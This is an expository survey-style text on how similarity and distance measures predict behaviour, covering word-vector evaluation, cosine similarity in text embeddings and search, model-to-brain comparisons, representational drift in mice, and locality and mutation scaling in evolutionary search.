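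Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo (2016), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance*, trained nine sets of word vectors with word2vec, a standard method that learns a word's vector from the words around it. The sets differed only in the size of the context window, which ranged from 1 to 30 words on either side of the word. Chiu and colleagues ranked the sets by each word-similarity test and by performance on three tagging tasks, then correlated the rankings. The table shows five of the eight similarity tests.

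| Word-similarity test | Finding phrases | Finding names | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | −0.90 | −0.75 | −0.88 |
| MEN | −0.98 | −0.83 | −0.97 |
| Rare Word | −0.57 | −0.29 | −0.50 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| SimLex-999 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Six of the eight tests correlated negatively with all three tasks, so choosing vectors by any of them would have been worse than choosing at random. Chiu and colleagues suggest that wide windows capture a word's topic, while narrow ones capture its grammatical function. Vectors score higher on most of the tests when they place related words close together, which favours wide windows, but tagging depends on grammatical function. SimLex-999 is the exception because its ratings separate similarity from relatedness.

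These correlations are extreme partly because only one setting varied. Most scores rose or fell steadily with window size, and two steady trends have a rank correlation near 1 or −1 whatever their cause. The result shows that a word-similarity test can point in the wrong direction, but it is weak evidence that such tests usually do, or that SimLex-999 is a good predictor in general.

Other studies from the same period found that how well intrinsic tests predict performance depends on the task. *Massively Multilingual Word Embeddings* (2016) compared 17 sets of vectors and found that word similarity scores correlated at 0.386 with document classification but only 0.007 with parsing. *Automated Generation of Multilingual Clusters for the Evaluation of Distributed Representations* (2016) used an intrinsic test of finding the odd one out in a group. Scores on this test correlated above 0.97 with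 sentiment analysis but poorly with finding phrases. *Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations* (2016) reports better and more consistent predictions from a test that uses canonical correlation analysis to compare word vectors with linguistic features annotated by experts.

Intrinsic tests of current models also have a mixed record. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) relates a measure of neighbourhood retention to scores on MTEB, a large benchmark for text embeddings. The rank correlation reached 0.888 on some tasks but was weak on others, possibly because nearly all the models did well on them.

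### Frequent words

Later language models such as BERT give a word a different vector in each sentence, but the cosines between these vectors can still be misleading. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that cosines between BERT vectors understate the similarity of frequent words. They used pairs of sentences that share a word, with expert labels for whether the word has the same meaning in both. They treated a cosine of at least 0.8, the threshold that worked best on the training pairs, as a prediction that the meaning was the same. In the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, the experts judged the meaning to be the same in 54 per cent of pairs, but the cosines predicted this for only 25 per cent.

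The effect remained after Zhou and colleagues controlled for how many senses a word has. They attribute it to the vectors of a frequent word's occurrences spreading over a larger region, which leaves fewer of them within a small angle of any given vector. The radius of the smallest sphere around the vectors of ten occurrences of a word correlated at 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. However, their formal argument covers only two dimensions.

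In a second dataset, adding word frequency to a linear regression as a simple correction raised the explained variance in human ratings only from 44.3 to 44.6 per cent. The survey *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022) describes a later method that discounts each vector's length according to the word's frequency, and reports that this resolves the problem.

### What a cosine of 0.8 means in current models

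Steck and colleagues recommend making cosine similarity part of training, and most current text-embedding models do so by using a cosine-based contrastive loss on whole sentences or passages. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six widely used models with human ratings of 1,379 sentence pairs. All six ordered the pairs much as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86.

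Cosine values were not comparable across models. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 out of 1 for one model and 0.19 for another. The table shows the results of accepting every pair with a cosine of at least 0.8. Precision is the share of accepted pairs that people also rated at least 0.8.

| Model | Rank correlation with people | Pairs accepted | Precision | Precision after calibration |
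|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% | 84.7% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

People rated 24.5 per cent of all pairs at least 0.8, so for e5-base, the model with the highest rank correlation, the threshold did little better than picking pairs at random. To fix this, Tacheny fits a rising curve that converts each model's cosines to the human scale. A single threshold then works for all the models, but the curve cannot correct a pair that a model ranks too high or too low. The fitted scale also failed to match human ratings on two datasets whose raters had different instructions.

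*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested whether other formulas rank pairs of texts better than cosine similarity. It compared 19 formulas across 19 models and seven datasets on similarity, paraphrase and inference. In the ten models whose variance was spread over many dimensions, the best alternative improved the rank correlation with the correct answers by an average of 0.001. In the other nine, where a few dimensions held much of the variance, the average improvement was 0.055. The best formulas compared the rank order of the coordinates or summed absolute differences, which limits the influence of a few large coordinates.

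When Parupudi removed the dominant directions, cosine regained most of its lost performance. The problem resembles the stretched item vectors, in which one large coordinate hid a difference in the other. Most of the models trained on cosine were in the well-spread group, so training on cosine usually closes the gap with the alternatives, but E5-Mistral was trained on cosine and still did better with the alternatives.

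### Cosine and relevance in search

*Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval* (2026) points out that a document's similarity to a search query is a good guide to its relevance but doesn't guarantee it. Yoo (2026), in *Topic Is Not Agenda*, measured the difference on 1.6 million scientific papers. An algorithm used citations to group the papers into sub-fields and then into narrower research agendas. Yoo checked how many of each paper's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity belonged to the same group.

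For Gemini Embedding, the best of four models, 52.4 per cent of the neighbours came from the same sub-field but only 21.0 per cent from the same agenda. Both figures are far above chance, which is below 0.05 per cent for agendas. SPECTER2, which was trained on citations, had the lowest averages, at 44.7 per cent for sub-fields and 15.2 per cent for agendas.

The agenda figures understate the models' quality because many queries had fewer than ten correct neighbours to find. Agendas with more than one paper averaged 19 papers, and the search pool contained fewer than half of the papers in the citation data. On 80 separate queries, keyword search followed by reranking on citation counts matched the agenda better than Gemini did, by 59.6 to 50.6 per cent. But the reranking had an advantage because it used the same citation data that defined the agendas. Yoo presents the reranking as a diagnostic,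 not a proposed search method.

Training on cosine may also discard useful information, because the length of a document's vector could indicate how relevant the document tends to be. Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, trained search models with four scores: cosine, the dot product, and two variants, one ignoring only the query vector's length and the other only the document vector's. The table gives NDCG@10, which measures the quality of the top ten results out of 100. BEIR is a varied set of search tasks, and BRIGHT contains queries that require reasoning.

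| Model and test | Cosine | Dot product | Ignores query length | Ignores document length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, BEIR | 41.0 | 43.5 | 44.0 | 42.5 |
| Contriever, BRIGHT | 7.4 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| RetroMAE, BEIR | 38.3 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, BEIR | 44.8 | 13.4 | 21.1 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, BRIGHT | 11.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 13.5 |

Cosine was the worst choice for Contriever and RetroMAE, which had already been pretrained for search. For Qwen3, a general language model, the two scores that kept the document vector's length failed badly. The score that keeps only the query vector's length ranks documents exactly as cosine does, because that length multiplies every document's score equally. Its advantage over cosine therefore comes from training, where longer query vectors produce larger updates. Feng and Watanabe found that cosine worked best on tasks where the two inputs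 are interchangeable, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

Further training can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) tested models on queries that asked for arguments on one side of a claim. The original models returned many arguments for the wrong side. Fine-tuning reduced these errors, but the models then returned more arguments about the wrong claim.

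Some errors do not depend on training. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) use results from learning theory to show that the number of dimensions limits which sets of documents can appear together at the top of a ranking. With one dimension and a dot-product score, for example, documents at −1, 0 and 1 always rank in that order or its reverse, so no query can return the documents at −1 and 1 as its top two. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but even the best models failed on LIMIT, a dataset of very simple queries that Weller and colleagues built.

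## Comparing models with brains and human judgments

Neuroscientists also use similarity scores to choose among models, comparing each model with a brain or a person. Most of these scores are forms of linear predictivity. A researcher shows the same stimuli to a network and to an animal or person, fits a matrix W that maps the network's activations X onto the recorded responses, and scores the fit on held-out stimuli. The researcher then ranks many networks by score, often using each network's best layer, to find the best available model of the recorded part of the brain.

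Human judgments can take the place of recordings. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, used a dataset called THINGS odd-one-out, which contains 4.7 million judgments. In each trial, a person saw three of 1,854 photographs of objects and picked the odd one out. To predict these choices from a network, Avitan and Golan compute the similarities between its transformed representations, S = (XW)(XW)ᵀ. The probability that picture a is the odd one out then depends on how similar the other two are:

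P(a) = exp(S_bc/T) / ( exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T) )

T sets how random the choices are. A person's choice on this task matches the majority of other people's choices only 67.8 per cent of the time, which is roughly the best any model could achieve. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

The form of W determines how far the fit can reshape a representation. The table averages Avitan and Golan's results for 20 vision networks.

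| What the fit may do | Weights to fit, for 1,024 features | Mean accuracy | Gap between best and worst network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 43.2% | 16.8 points |
| Rescale each feature | 1,024 | 49.4% | 15.9 points |
| Mix features into 30 new ones | 30,720 | 55.7% | 8.2 points |
| Mix features freely | about 1 million | 55.5% | 8.9 points |

Fitting raises accuracy but makes the networks harder to tell apart. Without fitting, a vision transformer trained to classify images scored 53.7 per cent, and a version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, scored 47.8. With free mixing, they scored 59.3 and 59.6.

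### Recovering a known model

Nobody knows which network is most like a human, so human data cannot show whether the ranking is right. Avitan and Golan therefore ran simulations in which they knew the answer:

1. They fitted each of the 20 networks to the human judgments, with free mixing, and set T so that its simulated choices would be as variable as people's.
2. They chose one fitted network as the source and drew simulated choices from it for new sets of three pictures.
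3. They fitted all 20 networks to these choices from scratch, including the source network.
4. They tested the fits on pictures that had not appeared in training. The method succeeded if the source network predicted the choices best.

They used each network as the source 30 times for every amount of data, which gave 600 simulations per amount.

| Number of networks | What the method had to identify | Simulated training judgments | Correct |
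|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | The source network | Thousands | Below 20% |
| 20 | The source network | 100,000 | Below 50% |
| 20 | The source network | 4.2 million | Just below 80% |
| 30 | The source network | 4.2 million | About 70% |
| 30 | Its type of training (three types) | 4.2 million | 73.7% |
| 30 | Its type of architecture (two types) | 4.2 million | 70.3% |

With 20 networks, guessing would be right 5 per cent of the time, so the scores carry information. But even with more than four million judgments, the method picked the wrong network in over a fifth of the simulations. It also often failed to identify the architecture, a much easier task in which guessing would be right about half the time. The extra weights fitted for wider networks do not explain the errors, because recovery did not improve when Avitan and Golan reduced every network to 500 features.

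When the method identified the wrong network as the source, it chose some networks more often than others, and it most often chose the version of CLIP that had narrowly come first on the human data. That lead is therefore weak evidence that this version of CLIP resembles people more than the other networks do.

Avitan and Golan link the errors to how much fitting a network to human judgments changes its pairwise distances between pictures. They measure this shift as 1 minus the correlation between the distances before and after fitting. It was 0.17 for CLIP and 0.62 for Inception-ResNet-v2, one of the networks that the method often failed to recover. In a regression, networks with larger shifts were harder to recover, as were those whose fitted representations had more effective dimensions.

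A likely reason is that fitting can alter a network so heavily that it no longer resembles the original. In step 3, every network starts again from its original representation, and a penalty discourages large changes. A network that was already close to the human pattern may then need less change than the source network to reproduce the simulated choices.

### Predicting well or identifying the right model

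Networks A and B from the earlier example are an extreme case of why flexible fits hide differences. Their hidden layers are related by an invertible linear map, so a linear fit can make the same predictions from either. Without a penalty on W, the two networks always receive the same score, however much data the researcher collects. A comparison without fitting could distinguish them, since their CKA is only 0.71.

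Avitan and Golan repeated their simulations with less flexible fits and found that the source network became easier to identify while accuracy on human judgments fell. However, they used the same restriction to generate the choices and to fit them. With no fitting, the source network makes exactly the predictions that generated the choices, so another network can predict them better only because of random variation. No existing network reproduces human judgments that exactly without fitting, so the simulations' design partly explains why the source network was so easy to identify in this case.

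Some fitting is also justified, because a network may have the same features as people but in different proportions, and because people differ from one another. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing pictures on which the candidate networks disagree and restricting the map, for example by preventing features from cancelling each other.

Their results cover one behavioural task, and they caution that the size of the problem may differ for brain recordings. Recovering the true model is also only a minimum requirement, because the simulations always included it among the candidates, whereas in a real comparison every candidate is wrong to some degree.

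### Inputs that match only inside the network

Researchers normally use natural stimuli to measure how well models fit brain and behavioural data. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead tested networks with artificial stimuli called model metamers. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical to a person. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations in a network as a natural image or sound.

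To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues recorded a layer's activations for a natural image. They then started from random noise and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent until the layer's activations matched. Every later layer then matches too, so the network gives the metamer the same label as the original. They kept only metamers that received the same label and whose activations matched the original's far better than those of random pairs of natural stimuli match each other.

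About 20 people per experiment then sorted the images into 16 categories. If the network ignores only differences that people also ignore, people should put the metamer in the same category as the original. For all ten standard vision networks, people recognised fewer metamers from deeper layers. Metamers from early layers mostly looked like the original images and were easy to recognise. At the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise, people performed near chance (about 6 per cent). The networks recognised the metamers as accurately as they recognised natural images. Two networks trained to recognise spoken words gave a similar result.

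Feather and colleagues then tried other kinds of training and architecture:

| Change to the vision network | Effect on people's recognition of its metamers |
|---|---|
| Self-supervised training, without labels | Better at middle layers in some networks, near chance at the last |
| Training images altered to reduce reliance on texture | No improvement |
| Adversarial training (on inputs altered to cause mistakes) | Clearly better at late layers, but still below natural images |
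| Training on random alterations of the same size | No comparable improvement |
| Filtering that reduces distortion when layers shrink the image | Much better at middle layers, little change at the last |

The 16-way task makes these results look somewhat better than they are, because people can often guess the category of a badly distorted image.

Scores for predicting brain activity did not reveal the problem. The first five networks included those ranked first, second and fourth on a widely used benchmark of neural prediction. Across 26 vision networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between metamer recognition and benchmark scores for any of four visual areas, after correcting for multiple tests. Across 17 hearing networks, the correlation between metamer recognition and prediction scores for the whole auditory cortex was −0.06. Comparisons by RSA led to similar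 conclusions.

This result makes sense because a linear map gives the same prediction whenever the activations are the same. Even a network that predicts brain responses to photographs well must therefore predict nearly the same response to a photograph of a dog and to its noise-like metamer. If a person recognises only the photograph, some of the brain activity behind recognition must differ between the two, and a benchmark without metamers cannot detect the network's error.

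Other networks also failed to recognise most of a standard network's late-layer metamers, and the ones they recognised more often tended to be those that people recognised. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores some differences that neither people nor other networks ignore. People might have individual quirks like these too, but nobody can yet make metamers for a human brain. Passing the test would also prove little, because a network that only copied its input would pass.

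### Neural activity that drifts while behaviour stays the same

In mice, the neural representation of a task can change while behaviour stays the same. In 2017, Driscoll and colleagues published recordings of several hundred neurons in the mouse posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in navigation. For about a month, the mice ran through a familiar virtual maze, turning left or right according to a visual cue. Their performance stayed stable, but of the neurons strongly tuned to a location, 60 per cent changed their tuning within two weeks and 80 per cent within 30 days. Neuroscientists call this change *representational drift*.

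Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, used these recordings to test whether a fixed readout could survive the drift. They fitted a linear decoder M that estimates the mouse's position, speed or direction x from the activity z:

x = Mᵀz

A change Δz in the activity does not affect the estimate if MᵀΔz = 0, just as changes in the difference between network A's two inputs do not affect its output. If all drift met this condition, the brain could keep reading the activity in the same way.

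Within a single day, the decoder located the mouse to within 47 centimetres on average, compared with about 1.5 metres by chance. Decoders fitted on one day did worse on other days, and the error grew with the time between them. A single decoder fitted to several days together did only slightly worse than separate daily decoders, and better than it would have if the neurons had drifted at random. Most, but not all, of the drift therefore left the information about the task intact. Rule and colleagues calculate that changing the decoder's weights by about 12 to 25 per cent per session would be enough to compensate.

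Whether a similarity measure detects drift depends on which transformations it ignores. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (2026) cites earlier findings that drift within a brain region is consistent with a rotation of the population's activity. If z becomes Qz for a rotation Q, the activity before and after matches perfectly under CKA and Procrustes distance, while a neuron-by-neuron comparison shows a large change. A fixed decoder fails, but replacing its weights M with QM restores its output exactly. A rotation-invariant measure would therefore correctly predict the animal's stable behaviour only if the brain updates its readout.

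Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, describe one way the brain could read out information reliably while its representations drift. They find that this drift does not behave like a steady accumulation of small random changes. If it instead comes in abrupt jumps that affect a few neurons at a time, a readout can adapt by relying on the neurons that have not jumped.

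Some of what looks like drift may come from changes in the animal's behaviour. In *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, Sadeh and colleagues (2022) point out that arousal and movement strongly affect neural activity, so if a mouse is calmer or runs less on a later day, its neurons may respond differently to the same stimulus. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (2026) attributes part of the drift to changes in how animals take in a stimulus. On these accounts, the animals' behaviour was less stable than their task performance suggested.

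Such changes do not seem to explain every case. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* (2024) reports that neurons gradually change which orientation of a visual pattern they respond to most. Excluding the half of these shifts most affected by running and arousal made little difference to the overall drift. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (2025) proposes that drift could occur even if the connections between neurons stay the same.

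Neural responses drift more in some brain areas than in others. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* (2023) found that responses to odours in the olfactory bulb, the first stage of smell processing, stayed relatively stable over months, both in single neurons and in the population.

### When different measures agree

Sometimes the choice of similarity measure makes little difference. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2025) used RSA to analyse brain scans of eight people looking at photographs of natural scenes. The study divided the cortex into 180 areas and compared each area's responses across people and with those of vision and language networks. It found two routes from the early visual areas, one related to the layout of scenes and the other to people and animals.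 Vision networks matched both routes, while language networks matched mainly the second.

The main analysis used Pearson correlation. Comparing the tables of pairwise distances by rank correlation instead gave the areas scores for similarity between people that correlated at 0.99 with the original scores. With CKA, corrected for small-sample bias, the correlation was 0.91. CKA gave relatively higher scores to the areas that respond to people and animals, but both alternatives recovered the two routes, so that finding does not depend on using Pearson correlation.

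These results do not show that any of the measures predicts behaviour. Participants had to say whether they had seen each picture before, but the study did not test the similarity scores against their answers. All three measures also compare pairwise similarities between the same responses to the same pictures, so they share many weaknesses. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla acknowledge one of them, which is that subtle dimensions relevant to behaviour may have little effect on their scores.

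Differences in signal quality between brain areas can also make similarity measures agree. Areas with noisy scans tend to score low on any measure, and areas with clear signals can score high. Two measures can therefore rank 180 areas in nearly the same order and still disagree about which of two networks is more like a given area.

The correlations do limit how differently the measures can perform. Suppose one measure has no correlation with some behaviour across the areas, and a second measure correlates with the first at r. The second measure's correlation with the behaviour can then be at most

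√(1 − r²)

in size. For r = 0.99 this is 0.14, and for r = 0.91 it is 0.41. Measures that agree almost perfectly must therefore succeed or fail together, but their agreement cannot show which.

The choice of pictures affected the results more than the choice of measure. When Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla used only scenes without people or animals, the similarity between participants dropped sharply in the areas along the second route. The two routes did not appear in a separate dataset of isolated objects, which had different participants and a different task.

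## Distances between programs and between network weights in evolutionary search

Evolutionary search finds programs, designs or neural networks by keeping a population of candidates, each stored as a code such as a string of bits, a program text or a list of network weights. It runs each candidate and gives its behaviour a score, called fitness. It then selects candidates with good scores and makes new ones by altering the code of one (mutation) or combining the codes of two (crossover).

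Evolutionary search relies on small changes to a program or a network's weights causing small changes in behaviour, a property called *locality*. Without it, the offspring of a good candidate are little better than random guesses. A researcher who limits the size of mutations is therefore using distance between programs or between weights as a proxy for distance between behaviours.

### Small and large edits to a program

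Suppose a trading program compares the current price p with an average price m. The table shows its decisions when m is 10 and p is 8, 12, 9 and 15.

| Program | Symbols changed | Decisions | Share of decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `buy if p > m else sell` | – | sell, buy, sell, buy | – |
| `buy if p <= m else sell` | 1 | buy, sell, buy, sell | 100% |
| `sell if (m - p) * 2 >= 0 else buy` | 10 | sell, buy, sell, buy | 0% |

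The same holds for any other prices. Replacing one symbol reverses every decision, while the long rewrite changes none.

### Locality in grammatical evolution

In grammatical evolution, a string of bits encodes a program indirectly. Each group of eight bits gives a number from 0 to 255, and these numbers determine, in order, which rules of a grammar are used to build the program. Where four rules are available, the number's remainder after division by 4 determines the rule. Six of the eight bits do not affect that remainder, so flipping them does not change the program. Any numbers left over once the program is complete also have no effect.

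A bit flip that changes which rule is chosen can change the meaning of every later number. *On the Locality of Grammatical Evolution* (Rothlauf and Oetzel, 2006) uses a grammar in which the numbers 2, 3, 2, 0, 2, 2, 2, 1, 3, 0 produce the formula log(sin(exp(cos(x)))). The first 2 means "apply a function to an expression", and the 3 after it selects the logarithm. If a bit flip changes the first 2 to a 3, the expression becomes a single symbol and the next number selects 1 as that symbol, so the whole program is the constant 1.

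To measure how often this happens, Rothlauf and Oetzel created 1,000 random strings of 160 bits and flipped each bit in turn. They represented the programs before and after each flip as trees and counted the edits (adding, deleting or relabelling one node) needed to turn one into the other. They did this for two standard problems: guiding an artificial ant along a trail of food and finding a formula that fits a set of points. The table gives approximate shares of all flips.

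| Effect of flipping one bit | Ant | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Program unchanged | 82% | 94% |
| One edit | 14% | 3% |
| Two to four edits | 3% | 2% |
| Five or more edits | 1% | 1% |

Large jumps look rare here only because most flips leave the program unchanged. For the ant, 78 per cent of the flips that changed the program amounted to a single edit, and about 8 per cent amounted to five or more. For the formula, the figures were 45 per cent and about 14 per cent.

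Rothlauf and Oetzel then compared a simple search that flips bits, keeping a new program only if its fitness is higher, with a search that makes a minimal change directly to the program tree at every step. Averaged over 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps, direct editing found better programs on both problems. Poor locality may not explain the whole gap. If flips during the search had as little effect as flips on random strings, the bit-flipping search for a formula changed its program only about 60 times in 1,000 steps. Rothlauf and Oetzel argue, however, that more steps would not have helped. Medvet (2017), in *A Comparative Analysis of Dynamic Locality and Redundancy in Grammatical Evolution*, names low locality and a large share of changes without effect as reasons why offspring may fail to inherit their parents' traits.

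Tree edits are themselves only a proxy for behaviour, since replacing `>` with `<=` counts as one edit. Galván-López, McDermott and colleagues, in *Defining Locality in Genetic Programming to Predict Performance*, therefore measure how much a mutation changes a program's fitness. They start from Rothlauf's formula, which adds up the following over all pairs of neighbouring codes:

| d(program 1, program 2) − smallest possible distance between different programs |

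If the smallest distance is 1, a mutation that changes nothing adds 1 to the sum, as much as a mutation that makes two edits. Galván-López and colleagues compare this measure with versions that do not penalise mutations without effect. The choice matters because many of the mutations they sampled in the ant problem left fitness unchanged. Two ants with equal fitness can still behave differently, since they can collect the same amount of food by different routes.

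### Fitness-distance correlation

Another approach asks whether fitness rises as candidates get closer to the best solution. In 1995, Jones and Forrest proposed *fitness-distance correlation* (FDC) in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*. For a sample of n candidates with fitness fᵢ and distance dᵢ from the nearest optimum,

FDC = (1/n) Σᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)(dᵢ − d̄) / (σ_F σ_D)

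where f̄ and d̄ are the means and σ_F and σ_D the standard deviations. For strings of bits, the distance is usually the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. If fitness is the number of 1s in a string, the optimum is all 1s and FDC is −1.

Fitness distance correlation (FDC) was meant to predict how well a genetic algorithm, a common form of evolutionary search, would perform on a problem with a known optimum. Jones classed a problem as easy if its FDC was −0.15 or lower, and as misleading if it was 0.15 or higher, because fitter solutions then tend to be farther from the optimum. Values in between indicated a difficult problem, unless a plot of fitness against distance showed another pattern. Jones and Forrest report that FDC correctly identified as easy some problems that were designed to deceive the search. It also indicated when one way of encoding numbers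 as bits would work better than another.

Altenberg (1997), in *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis*, built a counterexample in which fitness falls with the number of switches between 0 and 1 along the string. Swapping all the 0s and 1s leaves the number of switches unchanged, so a string and its opposite have the same fitness. If one of them is d positions from the optimum in a string of length L, the other is L − d away. Their average distance is therefore L/2 whatever their fitness, so the fitness distance correlation (FDC) is 0. A small adjustment that makes the string of all 1s the only optimum barely changes this. Altenberg also adjusted the fitness values so that the plot of fitness against distance showed no useful pattern.

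Fitness distance correlation (FDC) therefore predicts a difficult problem, but crossover makes it fairly easy. In single-point crossover, two parents swap everything after a chosen position. The strings 111000 and 000111 each differ from the optimum, 111111, in three positions, yet swapping their second halves produces it in one step. Altenberg ran a genetic algorithm 200 times for each string length, using crossover without mutation.

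| String length | Runs that found the optimum | Average candidates tested in successful runs | Share of all possible strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 100% | 56,300 | 0.3% |
| 32 | 93% | 164,000 | 0.004% |
| 50 | 41% | about 1 million | 0.0000001% |

On average, random search would have to test half of all the strings. The falling success rate shows that the problem is not trivial, but the runs failed because populations lost their variety too early.

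When Altenberg replaced Hamming distance with a distance based on crossover, fitness distance correlation (FDC) predicted the result correctly. Mutation-based distances predicted performance when mutation was the only operator. Whether two codes are close depends on the moves the search can make. Jones had already suggested basing the distance on those moves.

One constructed function does not show how often fitness distance correlation (FDC) fails. Galván-López and colleagues cite two other works with examples where FDC is misleading, but they also cite many successful applications. *A Study of Fitness Distance Correlation as a Difficulty Measure in Genetic Programming* (Tomassini, Vanneschi and colleagues, 2005) extended its use to evolved programs. FDC is hard to use in practice because calculating it requires knowing the optimum, which is usually what the search is trying to find.

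### Distances between network weights

Evolutionary search can also mutate the weights of a neural network. The distance between two sets of weights is just as unreliable a guide to behaviour, because some changes, such as reordering neurons, can alter the weights a lot without altering the function the network computes. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018) tracked three networks during training from different random starting weights. Their weights started far apart and moved further apart, while their outputs started nearly the same and changed in similar ways.

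Differences in weights may still encourage differences in behaviour. *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (2022) tested a penalty that pushed the weight vectors of several networks towards right angles to each other. It notes that distance between weights does not guarantee different functions, but suggests that such a penalty could make the networks' functions more diverse.

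The opposite error, a small change in weights that causes a large change in behaviour, is the greater danger for mutation. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients*, illustrate it with a model that has two weights and two outputs:

y₀ = 100 w₀x₀, y₁ = 0.1 w₁x₁

With both inputs at 1, adding 0.01 to w₀ changes the first output by 1, but adding 0.01 to w₁ changes the second by only 0.001. If both weights are mutated by the same amount, a mutation small enough to be safe for the first output hardly affects the second, and one large enough to change the second usefully ruins the first.

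### Scaling mutations by their effect on outputs

Lehman and colleagues measure a mutation δ by how much it changes the network's outputs on I inputs that the parent met during its own evaluation:

divergence = (1/I) Σᵢ ‖ output(xᵢ; w + δ) − output(xᵢ; w) ‖²

The simplest remedy shrinks or enlarges the whole mutation until the divergence reaches a chosen level. In the two-weight model this protects w₀ but leaves w₁ almost unchanged. A second remedy scales each weight's mutation separately. It estimates the sensitivity s of the outputs to a weight w from the gradients of the outputs yₖ, then divides that weight's mutation by s:

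s = √( Σₖ ( (1/I) Σᵢ |∂yₖ(xᵢ)/∂w| )² )

In the model, the sensitivities are 100 and 0.1. Mutations of 0.01 become 0.0001 and 0.1, and each changes its output by 0.01.

This *absolute* version is slow because it needs a separate gradient calculation for every input. A faster *summed* version adds the gradients before measuring their size, but gradients of opposite sign can cancel. With inputs of 1 and −1, the gradients for w₀ are 100 and −100, so the most sensitive weight appears to have no effect. A *second-order* version avoids this by estimating how the divergence curves in the direction of the mutation.

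Lehman and colleagues compared these versions with ordinary mutations in a simple evolutionary algorithm and tuned the mutation strength separately for each method and type of task.

| Task | Network | Result compared with ordinary mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a sequence of four bits has an odd number of 1s | Recurrent, about 1,300 weights | All three gradient versions were faster |
| Steer a robot through a maze with distance sensors | 16 hidden layers, 1,266 weights | Second-order was faster; summed was no different |
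| The same maze | 32 to 101 layers, about 200,000 to 1 million weights | Summed solved it in more runs, and also beat second-order |
| Maze seen from above, as pixels | 17 layers, 25,805 weights | Summed and second-order were faster |
| Maze in first-person view, as pixels | 20,573 weights | Summed and second-order solved it in more runs |

Ordinary mutation had some success on the small tasks, solving the bit task in 17 of 20 runs. On the sensor maze, only the absolute version succeeded in all 20 runs, but by the end its lead over ordinary mutation was not statistically significant. Rescaling the whole mutation performed poorly in that maze. The summed version gave no benefit with the small maze network but was the best of the methods tested with the large ones. Lehman and colleagues do not know what determines which version works.

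Sensitivity-scaled mutations were also safer than ordinary ones when applied to finished solutions to the bit task. The networks kept more of their performance, whichever method had produced them. The check on safety is still local, however. A mutated robot may enter a part of the maze that its parent never saw, and the recorded inputs give no information about how much its behaviour has changed there.

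### Choosing step size by behaviour

Other methods also define distance by what a system does, as the bisimulation metrics do for states, but use it for different purposes. Trust-region methods in reinforcement learning limit how much an update may change a policy's action probabilities. Novelty search selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones, and MAP-Elites keeps the best candidate found for each of many types of behaviour.

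Search can also take place in a learned space where nearby points represent similar programs. *Latent Heuristic Search* (2026) represents rules for solving the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding a short route through a set of cities, as vectors. Rules with similar characteristics and performance tended to lie close together, which lets the search move gradually towards better regions.

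In *ELMER*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) instead trained a language model to make mutations that change behaviour by a requested amount. The model rewrites a plain-language description of a trading policy and translates it into a program. The distance between parent and child is the share of time steps at which their trading signals differ, the same measure as in the table of three trading programs. During training, Siper and colleagues compared children of the same parent and rewarded the model for preferring the one whose distance better matched the requested low, medium or high change.

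After this preference training, the rank correlation between requested and actual change was 0.82. It was 0.31 after training only on labelled examples, and 0.02 when the model received the words "low", "medium" and "high" without training that tied them to measured behaviour. When the request was low, 86 per cent of the edits changed only a numerical setting. When it was high, fewer than 1 per cent did, and about 20 per cent swapped one comparison operator for another, such as changing `>` to `<=`.

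Distance between program trees also tracked behaviour better for the language model's mutations than for those of a conventional method that edits the tree directly. Its rank correlation with behavioural distance was 0.88 for the language model and 0.44 for the conventional method. As in the benchmark tests of similarity measures, part of this difference may reflect a wider range of cases, because the language model was asked for all three sizes equally often.

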